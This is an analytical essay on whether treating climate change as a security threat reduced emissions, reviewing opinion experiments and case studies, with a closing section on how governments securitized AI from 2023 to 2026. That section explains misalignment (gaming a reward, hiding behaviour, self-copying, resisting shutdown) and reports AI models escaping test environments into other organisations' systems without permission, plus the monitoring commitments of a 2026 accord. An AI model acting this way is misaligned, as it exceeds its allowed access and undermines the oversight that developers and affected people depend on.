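| Answer | After the baseball article | After the soldier's piece on security |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are causing climate change | 16% | 38% |
| Climate change is very or extremely dangerous | 19% | 31% |
| Support for four policies to cut emissions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

About 16% of very conservative people who read about baseball would say that humans are causing climate change, compared with about 38% of those who read the soldier's piece. That 22-point difference is large for a text that takes about a minute to read, though about 62% of the piece's very conservative readers would remain unconvinced. If one American in ten is very conservative, a shift of that size among them alone would raise the national share who accept human-caused climate change by only about two percentage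 points.

The increase in concern, 12 people in 100, met only a weak standard of statistical significance. The percentages are estimates from a model that fits a smooth curve from the most liberal participants to the most conservative, rather than direct counts. The soldier's piece about the environment had nearly as large an estimated effect on belief in human causes as his piece about security, so the messenger may have mattered more than the subject. The estimate for the environment piece was less certain, however.

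None of the four pieces changed conservatives' support for limits on power plant emissions, an international agreement, tax incentives for companies or stricter fuel standards. Motta and colleagues expect beliefs about climate change to influence views on policy eventually, and suggest that support did not change here because the pieces did not recommend any policy. That explanation is doubtful, because McCright and colleagues gave readers an argument for emission cuts and support still did not rise.

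In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) also tested messages that called for action. In July 2018 they gave 1,850 Americans a text that described climate change as a threat to either the environment or national security and urged a switch to renewable energy. The text named military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders or Democratic leaders as its source, or gave no source. When military leaders made the security case, more people believed that climate change threatens national security, but support for laws promoting renewable energy did not change.

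Republican leaders did slightly better, since their version of the security text seemed to raise support for those laws. Support fell when climate scientists made the same case. But the researchers used four named sources, two texts and seven questions, which gave them 56 comparisons even before they divided the sample by party. They counted some results as effects that would occur by chance one time in ten, so five or six of the apparent effects could be luck.

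*Do Source cues or frames matter* (Payne, Gainous and Merry, 2021) found that a message from the US military generally weakened the belief that humans cause climate change, among Democrats as well as Republicans. The Environmental Protection Agency was a more effective source, even though many conservatives dislike it. Together, these experiments leave it unclear whether messages from the military persuade people that climate change is real, and they give little reason to think that such messages raise support for cutting emissions.

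### Energy dependence

Some of the disagreement may come from the many meanings of "security". Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, separated three of them: instability abroad, threats close to home, and dependence on foreign energy. The message about energy dependence had the strongest effect. It made Republicans more concerned about climate change and Democrats less concerned, so using it on everyone might gain nothing overall.

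An earlier British experiment had similar results. According to McCright and colleagues, Matthew Lockwood (2011) found that arguments about energy security raised support for more renewable power, compared with arguments about climate change, but not for energy efficiency rules or climate aid to poorer countries. Similarly, Europe's response to the loss of Russian gas did more to promote wind farms than changes in people's homes.

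An energy argument can also leave out the climate. Indiana University's *Speaking through security or health* (2021) describes a student experiment in which Republicans' support for several policies fell only after they read an article that gave climate change as the reason for them. But leaving out the climate has a drawback. Luntz's 2010 research came with a warning that people who want independence from Middle Eastern oil may simply ask for more drilling at home, so campaigners should talk about security from dirty fuels as well as foreign ones. President Trump used the energy argument without the part about dirty fuels when he declared an energy emergency.

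### Climate migration

Warnings about climate migrants did worse than other security messages. Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Climate change–induced immigration to the United States has mixed influences*, gave Americans a mock news article that linked heat waves, drought, floods and hurricanes to rising immigration. People who already knew of the link tended to want to help immigrants and slow climate change. But telling people about it had the opposite effect, according to the University of Michigan's *Information about climate-induced migration spurs negative attitudes about immigrants*. The two findings are compatible because people who follow the subject are probably already more concerned about both issues. Only the second finding comes from random assignment, so only it shows the article's effect. The researchers warned that such messages may lead people to see migrants more negatively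 and as "possibly less human".

The article's wording may partly explain the reaction. It described bankrupt farmers and growing unrest in developing countries, and a critic quoted by Grist thought this could have provoked the reaction by presenting migration as a crisis. But politicians who issue such warnings tend to use similar language, such as Boris Johnson's "huddled masses", so the article was a fair test of what they say.

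*Effects of communicating the rise of climate migration on public perceptions* (Raimi, Sarge and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments, with 1,452 and 1,873 Democrats and Republicans. According to APSIA's *Communicating about climate change more effective*, concern about climate change and support for cutting emissions grew when people read about Americans who had to move within the United States. Stories about foreigners coming to the country did not have this effect, and European warnings have nearly always been about foreigners.

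Other research suggests that the public is not especially hostile to climate migrants. In *Changing Tides*, a conjoint experiment by Sabrina Arias and Christopher Blair, 2,160 people in the United States and Germany judged made-up migrants whose characteristics varied at random. Climate migrants were more popular than economic migrants and less popular than refugees, whether they were moving within a country or across borders. *In the Eye of the Storm*, by the same researchers, used a 2022 survey that was under way when Hurricane Ian struck. People exposed to the hurricane became more concerned about climate migration and more supportive of policies to address it. People seem to feel more sympathy for neighbours in trouble than for large numbers of migrants coming from abroad.

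The evidence on border control is less direct. Singh and Swanson cite an experiment by Lahav and Courtemanche in which describing immigration as a security threat raised support for limits on civil liberties. This makes it plausible that warnings about climate migration help politicians who want tougher borders, but people who express dislike of migrants in a survey do not necessarily support border barriers.

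### One text, read once

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinion a few minutes after people had read a single text. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that readers may forget the text within days, and that outside a survey they would hear opposing messages from politicians they support. People might also not read the text at all. In two experiments described by NewsLab, Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart let participants choose which news stories to open, and participants were more likely to pick climate stories about health than about national security.

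The experiments could also underestimate the effect of a security campaign, since reading one article can't match hearing ten years of speeches by generals. But Americans heard such speeches from 2007 onward, and McCright and colleagues found that the gap between Republicans and Democrats on climate change grew over that period. The gap might have grown faster without the speeches, but experiments of this kind can't show this.

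Most of the participants were also American, and several of the samples came from Mechanical Turk, whose users are more liberal and better educated than the US population. Security messages might work better in countries where climate change divides the parties less. For a change of opinion to affect emissions, legislators also have to notice it, pass a law and keep that law in place.

### Were voters the intended audience?

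Advocates of the security argument, such as Nils Gilman, can reply that they were mostly talking to officials, not voters. Rethinking Security's *Moving the immovable object* (2022) describes how warlike language in the United States helped persuade military and security officials to take climate change seriously. The Pentagon's adaptation plans show that officials listened.

Experiments on officials are much rarer than experiments on the public, since officials are few and busy. *Securitizing Climate Change* (Morgan 2019), an undergraduate study, tested the national security argument on political elites in Utah, but one study in one state is weak evidence about ministers and generals elsewhere.

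Large emission cuts, however, need the support of legislators who face re-election and so have reason to care about voters who accept the security argument but want no further cuts. Persuading politicians could still change voters' minds indirectly. In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, Republicans who read an environmental warning from Republican leaders became more likely to see climate change as a threat and somewhat more supportive of renewable energy laws, though the warning did not mention national security.

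## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives short answers to the four questions for each case. The last column estimates only the effect of the security argument, so Britain's entry is small even though its emissions fell by more than half.

| Case | What speakers wanted to protect | Who took up the problem | What they did or paid for | Effect of the security argument on emissions |
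|---|---|---|---|---|
| American military | Bases and readiness | Defense Department | Adaptation plans, construction, energy upgrades | Very small cuts |
| UN Security Council | Peace; for the islands, their land | Diplomats and peace missions | Debates, wording in mandates, advisers | None |
| European migration | Borders and stability | EU foreign policy and border officials | Monitoring, and border controls mostly wanted anyway | No visible cuts |
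| Arctic | Territory, sea routes, resources | Armed forces, state companies | Bases, icebreakers, oil and gas projects | No cuts |
| European energy after 2022 | Energy supply and the economy | European Commission, energy ministers | Faster permits for renewables, new gas terminals | Modest cuts |
| American energy emergency | Domestic energy supply | President, Interior and Energy departments | Faster permits for fossil fuels, obstacles to wind | Probably a small increase so far |
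| Britain | The economy and the climate; later, food supplies | Parliament and the energy department; later, the Foreign Office | Carbon budgets and wind power; later, a taskforce and an envoy | Probably small |

In nearly every case, officials took up the part of the problem that fitted their existing work. Most had no authority over power stations or cars.

European energy ministers also stuck to their usual work in 2022, but that work included the fuels that cause warming. Burning less gas directly addressed the danger they feared, and they had the legal power to make it happen. Both conditions seem to matter. Tuvalu meets only the first, since it needs lower emissions to survive but its government controls hardly any of them. The Pentagon met both on a small scale, since an aircraft that burns less fuel can fly further.

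Even that was not enough in the United States in 2025, when officials used similar powers to promote oil, gas and coal. Fear of energy dependence lowers emissions only where the cheapest secure energy sources happen to be low-carbon.

Britain fits the pattern least well. It cut emissions deeply under a law whose supporters relied mainly on economics and science, so a government can make large cuts without security as the main argument. In 2026, its intelligence analysts also went beyond their usual work by recommending forest protection.

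The seven cases were chosen because security arguments were prominent in them, so they are not a representative sample, and most involve rich countries. Some researchers have compared countries more systematically.

### Four countries

Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann studied how people in the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey argued about climate change as a security matter, and which policies followed. They sorted the arguments by whether speakers wanted to protect a territory, individual people or the whole planet. They also asked whether speakers described a danger, meaning a direct threat that calls for defence, or a risk, meaning a more distant possibility that calls for precaution. Together, these distinctions give six kinds of argument. For example, a general who warns that storms will wreck a naval base describes a territorial danger, and an aid official who wants farmers to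 insure against drought describes an individual risk.

*Die Versicherheitlichung von Klimawandel*, a project summary from the DFG, Germany's main research funder, compares climate security debates in four countries. In the United States, arguments about territorial danger prevailed, and the consequences were mainly adaptation in the defence sector. Germans talked more about danger to individuals, which helped the government to adopt mitigation measures and to give climate change a larger place in foreign and development policy. Mexicans used milder language, mostly about risks to individuals. This language and a separate debate about climate change as an environmental problem both contributed to the country's fairly ambitious climate policies. In Turkey the security argument never caught on, and rival arguments about economic growth and energy security helped to block climate policy.

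The Turkish result fits the American energy emergency well. Turkey has plenty of lignite, a dirty kind of coal, and very little gas, so a government worried about imports had a reason to mine it. The contrast between the United States and Germany is consistent with the theory that protecting territory favours adaptation, but it is harder to interpret because the two countries differed in many other ways. Germany had a Green party in government from 1998 to 2005, and American treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where coal and oil states have many votes. Such differences could explain both how Germans talked about climate change and the policies they adopted.

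### Ninety-three countries' security strategies

Anselm Vogler's doctoral thesis at the University of Hamburg, *Navigating External and Existential Threats* (2023), covered far more countries but looked mainly at what governments wrote. Vogler collected 310 national security strategies, defence white papers and similar documents that 93 countries published, nearly all between 2000 and 2020. He read each one and noted every environmental process described as a risk or threat. Where the same kind of institution had published several documents in one year, he counted them together, which left 300 entries.

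Climate change appeared in 54 percent of the entries, and in 73 percent of those from 2008 onward. Defence ministries mentioned it only slightly less often than other authors. The idea of climate change as a security issue did not start in the West. Mongolia's government warned in 1998 that climatic changes were harming the environment and the economy. In 2004 Burkina Faso's government devoted a whole page to the subject, including the idea that climate change compounds other problems. That was three years before CNA's retired generals popularised the phrase "threat multiplier".

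However, Vogler reports in *Climate Change and National Security Strategies* (2023), a summary for general readers, that about a quarter of the documents mention climate change only in passing. Those that say more focus on extreme weather. Many also link environmental change to armed conflict, and those from wealthy countries often warn of mass migration. The evidence for these two claims is weaker than for floods and heat.

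For *Tracking climate securitization* (2023), Vogler compared different ministries in the same countries. He took 70 defence publications and 50 of the national climate pledges that governments submit under the Paris Agreement, usually written by civil ministries such as those for the environment. They came from 39 countries. He examined whether the authors:

- wrote about direct effects, such as drought, or indirect ones, such as migration and war;
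- mentioned that people are causing climate change;
- presented the effects as certain or merely possible;
- placed them in the past and present or in the future.

Civil ministries usually mentioned the human causes of climate change and wrote about physical effects that were already happening. Defence ministries rarely mentioned the causes, wrote more about conflict and migration, and more often described the damage as lying in the future. Vogler explains this with organisational theory, according to which a bureaucracy describes a new problem in terms of the job it already has.

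The explanation is plausible, but the comparison may make the difference look larger than it is. A climate pledge sets out how a country will limit its emissions, so it can hardly avoid the human causes, and a defence strategy is supposed to discuss conflict. Still, defence ministries could have added a sentence on why the climate is changing, and most did not.

Vogler's thesis also examined what NATO's armed forces did in practice, with case studies of Canada, Estonia, France, Latvia and Slovenia. He found that they were widely aware of climate change but had fewer concrete plans, and that they put military capability ahead of emission cuts. They also struggled to provide the disaster relief they had promised, so armed forces can fall short even on the part of the problem that seems to suit them.

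In *Climate Change as a Threat to Security*, a study for the environmental group Germanwatch, Schultheiß and Künzel (2026) examined strategies and statements from Germany, Britain, Norway, the Philippines, Kenya and Vanuatu, and from six international bodies including NATO, the African Union and the Pacific Islands Forum. They chose the cases partly because documents were available in English. Most of these governments and organizations put national security first. They often described the harm to ordinary people but seldom set out rights or specific protections for them.

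Governments in this sample proposed cutting emissions but gave more weight to adaptation. Schultheiß and Künzel found few links to deeper economic changes, such as reducing dependence on imported energy. This omission is significant because fear of that dependence led to faster mitigation in Europe. They also found much more about storms and floods than about slow changes such as rising seas, even though slow changes are the main danger to Vanuatu and its neighbours.

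### Was climate change ever securitized?

Some scholars would object that none of these cases tests securitization, because the attempt to securitize climate change failed. A successful attempt should have made extraordinary measures acceptable, but Oels found none in climate policy. She cites Julia Maria Trombetta's examples of possible measures: the Security Council could have imposed emission targets, armies could have attacked polluting factories, and governments could have monitored each person's emissions. Few of those who called climate change a security threat wanted such measures, and most referred the problem back to the UN climate negotiations.

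Public concern was not enough either. Polls from 2005 to 2007 showed widespread and growing worry about climate change, but Oels points out that people can be worried without wanting emergency powers. She contrasts this with the aftermath of the 2001 terrorist attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, when leaders held repeated crisis talks and legislatures passed far-reaching laws with little consultation.

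The contrast with terrorism is particularly clear in the United States, Britain and Australia, which fought together in Afghanistan and Iraq. All three governments published major security or defence documents in 2002 or 2003 that treated terrorism as a leading threat. The American document mentioned climate change briefly, and the other two left it out. Nearly nine in ten Americans supported military action in Afghanistan in October 2001. The three governments expanded surveillance, police powers and border controls, and the United States created the Department of Homeland Security. During the same years, the Bush administration and Australia's government rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries.

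The responses differed partly because the problems did. A terrorist attack has a culprit and a date, and a president can respond with forces he already commands, whereas no country can stop global warming alone. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, attributed the difference to Americans' belief that action against terrorism, unlike emission cuts, would soon make them safer at an acceptable cost. But leaders influenced such beliefs. The Bush administration accepted the cost of two long wars while describing higher fuel prices as a threat to the American way of life.

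If the attempt to securitize climate change failed, the cases cannot show how emergency powers would affect emissions, but they do show what happens when officials treat climate change as routine security work, which is far more common. Oels reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the Paris School, a group of scholars who study the daily practices of soldiers, police and intelligence officers. She argues that these professionals absorbed climate change into methods they already used, such as scenario planning and early warning, and calls this the "climatization" of the security field.

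The EU's emergency permits for renewable energy come closest to an exception, but ministers named Russia as the enemy. Trombetta prefers a less demanding test, in which securitization succeeds if it leads to policies that governments would probably not have adopted otherwise. By that test, she finds an earlier success in the EU, where worries about energy supply and the climate together helped produce a common energy policy, including a goal of 20 percent renewable energy.

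### Lessons from the war on terror

A future disaster might yet produce a climate emergency. In the London School of Economics report *Climate Emergency and the Future of Civic Space*, Rangelov and Theros use the war on terror to work out what might follow. They distinguish three ways climate change could become a security issue. Scientists and activists may use the language of emergency to get more attention and money for the problem. Armed forces may take over the response to its effects. Or rulers may use it as a reason to govern without the usual legal limits.

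They worry that people who start with the first aim may help those with the other two, for example by exaggerating climate migration. Some governments that call climate change an emergency also prosecute climate protesters.

Rangelov and Theros use the USA Patriot Act to show how this might happen. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, drafts of an anti-terrorism law included indefinite detention of non-citizens and wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another. Congress rejected most of these ideas in 1996, but they returned in the Patriot Act, which became law about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Rangelov and Theros conclude that a crisis favours people whose proposals are already written, and that anyone who wants a different response should prepare it in advance.

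Europe's energy policy in 2022 followed this pattern, and the climate benefited because the Commission had already proposed faster permits before leaders asked for emergency rules. The pattern is more worrying for a sudden crisis caused by heat or failed harvests, because defence ministries have been writing plans for unrest and migration since the 2000s, and governments may use those.

Rangelov and Theros fear that security measures will become "a substitute rather than a catalyst" for dealing with climate change. They accept that terrorism and climate change are very different, and that attempts to securitize climate change have so far at most increased the attention it gets in ordinary politics. Their warning is based on an analogy, and they give no spending figures to show that such a substitution has begun.

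### Additional or diverted money

Without such figures, it remains possible that the spending on sea walls, advisers and border patrols was additional and took nothing away from mitigation. The cases support this view on money, since none offers a clear example of officials moving funds from emission cuts to climate adaptation or border control. The closest is Britain's cut to the aid budget that funds its climate projects abroad, but ministers justified that cut by citing the threat from Russia.

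If so, Deudney was only partly right. Security institutions did little about the causes of environmental damage, as he predicted, but they seem to have added their own work to climate policy without displacing much of it. Stronger military bases and better-informed mediators are useful results of that work. The advocates' main mistake, then, was to expect large emission cuts from institutions that had no means of making them.

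Attention and responsibility are harder to measure than money. Weir (2024), in *Has Climate Securitisation Obstructed Military Decarbonisation?*, asks whether the phrase "threat multiplier" has slowed cuts in military emissions. The phrase presents climate change as something that happens to a country, and a ministry that sees itself as a victim has less reason to count the fuel it burns. Vogler's finding that defence ministries rarely mention human causes is consistent with this. But Congress required the Pentagon to plan for lower emissions during the years when the phrase was most popular in Washington. Armed forces also had a simpler reason to neglect their emissions, since they need fuel to run ships and aircraft.

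Hardt and colleagues argue that northern governments divert responsibility when they talk about resilience and unstable regions, because this leaves most of the work of coping to poorer countries that have emitted far less per person. India, China and Kenya said much the same in the Security Council. But rich countries were failing to deliver the climate finance they had promised for domestic reasons, such as tight budgets and reluctant legislatures, and they probably would not have paid more if their diplomats had never mentioned security.

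### Which came first

Another weakness of the comparative studies is that governments may choose security language to suit policies they have already adopted. The four countries that Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann compared had taken very different positions on the Kyoto Protocol before climate security language revived in 2003. According to the University of Tübingen, Mexico's Congress approved the treaty unanimously in April 2000, and Germany ratified it in May 2002. The United States signed it in 1998 but never ratified it, and Turkey did not sign. Approval committed Mexico to little, since the treaty set no targets for developing countries. Even so, the two countries whose security language supposedly helped climate policy were the two that had already accepted the treaty.

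Looking further back does not settle the matter, because the language of threat is older too. Oels cites research that found German politicians and newspapers describing climate change as an existential threat around 1990, when the government set a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. According to the research, this language made such an ambitious target possible. But the same scientific findings may well have prompted both the alarm and the target, and the collapse of East German industry after reunification made early progress much easier.

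Europe's energy crisis is better evidence that security arguments change policy, since Russia's invasion came from outside and European governments had not planned for it. Trump had promised to expand drilling before he was elected, so his emergency declaration served a policy he had already chosen. Even in Europe, the security argument accounts for only part of the change.

The Pentagon kept working to protect its bases throughout changes in how its officials talked about climate change. They went from calling it a threat multiplier to calling it existential, and then Hegseth banned the subject. The work probably continued because it was part of running the bases.

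### Global emissions

The worldwide record is poor. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment of governments' policies published in November, finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years. Under current policies, the world would be about 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels in 2100. Meeting all government targets for 2030 and 2035 would lower that to 2.6°C, the same projection as a year earlier. Global emissions are still rising. The UN climate conference in Antalya ended that month with "no major deal", according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 27 November 2026* (2026).

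Things had gone better in the first five years after the 2015 Paris Agreement, when governments did enough to lower projected warming by a full degree, according to ABC News' *UK names a climate security envoy* (2026).

The timing of the stall does not show whether the security framing caused it, because the conclusion depends on the starting year. Schultheiß and Künzel note that the Security Council held many more climate debates between 2018 and 2024 than before, and Hardt and colleagues describe a rapid spread of climate security offices and policies in the same period. Counting from 2018, progress stopped soon after security language became common, which could suggest that the framing was to blame. But a decade of security language, starting with the Council's first climate debate and the CNA report in 2007, came before the largest improvement on record.

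Too much else changed in those years for either explanation to be convincing. Renewable power became much cheaper, and in 2025 clean sources met all of the growth in the world's electricity demand. But total energy demand rose, and governments approved new fossil fuel projects. The United States, Canada and New Zealand weakened their climate policies, and the American government also rejected the idea of climate security altogether. Climate Action Tracker attributes the stall to good and bad policies cancelling each other out, so a single global figure can hide large effects in individual countries.

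The projections are also imprecise. The latest estimate is 0.1°C higher than the 2021 to 2024 estimate of 2.6°C, but most of the difference comes from revised historical data and better policy projections. The effect of a few speeches, or even of Europe's emergency permits, would be far too small to detect in these estimates.

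## How governments came to treat AI as a security issue, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council first met on climate change in 2007, eighteen years after the first big debate over environmental security. It took up artificial intelligence seven weeks after a group of scientists and company heads warned that AI might wipe out humanity.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced systems. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the statement was a securitizing move with humanity as the referent object.

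The fear comes from how companies build these systems. Engineers train an AI system on examples and reward it for results instead of writing out its goals, so it may learn something other than what they meant. For example, if a company rewards a system for closing customer complaints quickly, the system may learn to mark them as solved without helping anyone. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. This is a nuisance in a complaints office, but the signers worried about far more capable systems that could hide such behaviour, copy themselves to other computers or block attempts to switch them off. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system. Critics answered that this was speculation and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as fraud and discrimination.

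### The claim reaches governments

Britain called the UN Security Council's debate on AI for 18 July 2023, as it had called the climate debate in 2007, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea of a new UN body for AI and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject and wanted experts to discuss it elsewhere, perhaps for several years. India and China had objected to the climate debates on similar grounds. The Council did not adopt anything at the meeting.

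That November, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether someone caused it on purpose or developers failed to keep a system in line with human intentions. They promised to cooperate but accepted no limits on what anyone could build. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

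President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required companies that trained models above a very high threshold of computing power to report the training and their safety test results to the government. The dangers it listed included help with biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so Biden relied on the authority of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. This was one of the few times that warnings of a threat that included loss of control led to a legal duty, and the duty was based on a security law.

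### Threat and risk in American texts

By then Americans were describing AI as a security matter in at least two ways. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 texts by American government bodies, technical and scientific organisations or experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 labels, some from securitization theory and others added after a first reading, then counted how often each label appeared and which ones appeared together.

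"Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. Passages about regulation also carried the "risk" label 66 times, but "threat" only 7 times and "adversary" once. "Militarization" and "adversary" appeared together 18 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that American officials use both threat language, which names an enemy, and risk language, which leads to monitoring and rules. Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann had drawn much the same distinction in climate debates. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's main example of risk language is Biden's order, where 20.3 percent of the labels they assigned were for regulation and 1.6 percent for militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, the shares were 3.3 and 10.7 percent,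 and the commissioners mentioned China 696 times. Two of the texts in the study contained no security language.

Scientists mostly described AI as a risk to humanity as a whole. In joint statements from meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, researchers from several countries warned of catastrophic risks and proposed international rules to manage them. The one-sentence statement on extinction is closer to threat language, because it mentions AI alongside nuclear war. Two other texts from outside government presented China as the danger. One was an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the other was Project 2025, a plan for a conservative presidency.

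The counts are only a rough guide. The researchers chose the texts themselves and do not report checking whether another reader would apply the same labels. Longer documents count for more in the totals, and the "control" label could cover export controls as well as control over an AI system. The order and the commission's report also differ in purpose and date, and were issued under different presidents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspect that threat language was more common under Trump than under Biden, but say they have too few texts to be sure. All the government texts predate Trump's second term, when policy changed most.

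### From safety to security

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and with it the duty to report. Three weeks later, at the third AI summit, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance tried to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity", as the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put it a year later (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris declaration. The British government complained, among other things, that the declaration did not deal adequately with national security.

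Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which was largely true for loss of control. It kept studying whether AI systems might deceive their overseers, and that summer it helped set up a £15 million fund for research on preventing misalignment.

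The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and to focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess rival countries' AI systems for weaknesses such as hidden backdoors, and to resist foreign regulation of American companies. The announcement did not mention loss of control.

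The following month the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, officials presented winning that race as essential to both national security and the economy. The law firm Skadden, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), highlighted the plan's emphasis on export controls, intellectual property protection and security screening as defences against foreign adversaries. Officials also recommended a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, to study how AI systems work internally and how to control them, so loss of control stayed on the American agenda as a subject for research.

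Other governments moved in the same direction, at least in the declarations they signed. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the Bletchley Declaration focused on safety, while the declaration countries signed in New Delhi in February 2026 emphasised security in AI systems and voluntary measures led by industry. At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

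The shift was partly a return to an older approach, because the commission that mentioned China 696 times had reported four years before the warning about extinction.

### Chips and copied models

The strictest measures, the American controls on chips, also came before that warning. Companies train advanced AI systems on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, most designed by the American company Nvidia. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling the best of these chips, or equipment for making them, to China without a licence. It gave China's military modernisation as the main reason, and tightened the rules a year later.

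Trump has applied the controls unevenly. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. That summer it let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December it offered to allow a much stronger chip for 25 percent. Officials who believed these chips would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to sell permission to export them. In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again just before Trump met President Xi Jinping, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

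A country that lacks chips can still learn from other people's models. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on its answers. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

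The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also mentions theft. In the passage quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), Trump told agencies to harden computer systems against "external threats" and to protect American inventions from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Two months before the order, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) reports that these included banks and large technology companies, and that Anthropic added another 150 organisations on the day of the order.

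The order also created a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release. PPC Land, a marketing news site, called this a full circle because Trump had abolished Biden's compulsory reporting 17 months earlier. The details of the review were confidential. In September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish them and objected to a secret process that gave the government priority access to the models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Wæver had warned that the security label shortens public debate, and here it kept outsiders from learning what the reviewers were testing for.

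### The Accord

In 2026, incidents involving AI systems gave officials a reason to return to the question of control. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta reported similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The systems had done things their developers did not want, but this was not a full loss of control, because the companies could still stop them. Some technology leaders suggested slowing down.

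On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the Accord covers AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead.

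The companies agreed to four layers of checks, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. First, they would monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team would check that this monitoring worked. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also check the monitoring. Fourth, an independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

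The Accord responds to misalignment more directly than anything else the administration had signed, but it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies accepted that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting companies to take responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

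The companies set deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without an outsider examining any of its models.

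Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. In the climate cases, officials mostly took up the part of the problem that fitted their existing work. An intelligence chief's usual work concerns foreign rivals, but the task force's first published deadlines concern what American companies do with their own systems.

### Talks with China

Trump had received Xi at the White House five days before the Accord. Xi wanted AI to stay "under human control" and Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical. The American statement schedules the next exchange "by November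 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026", and only the American statement uses the term "Super Intelligence".

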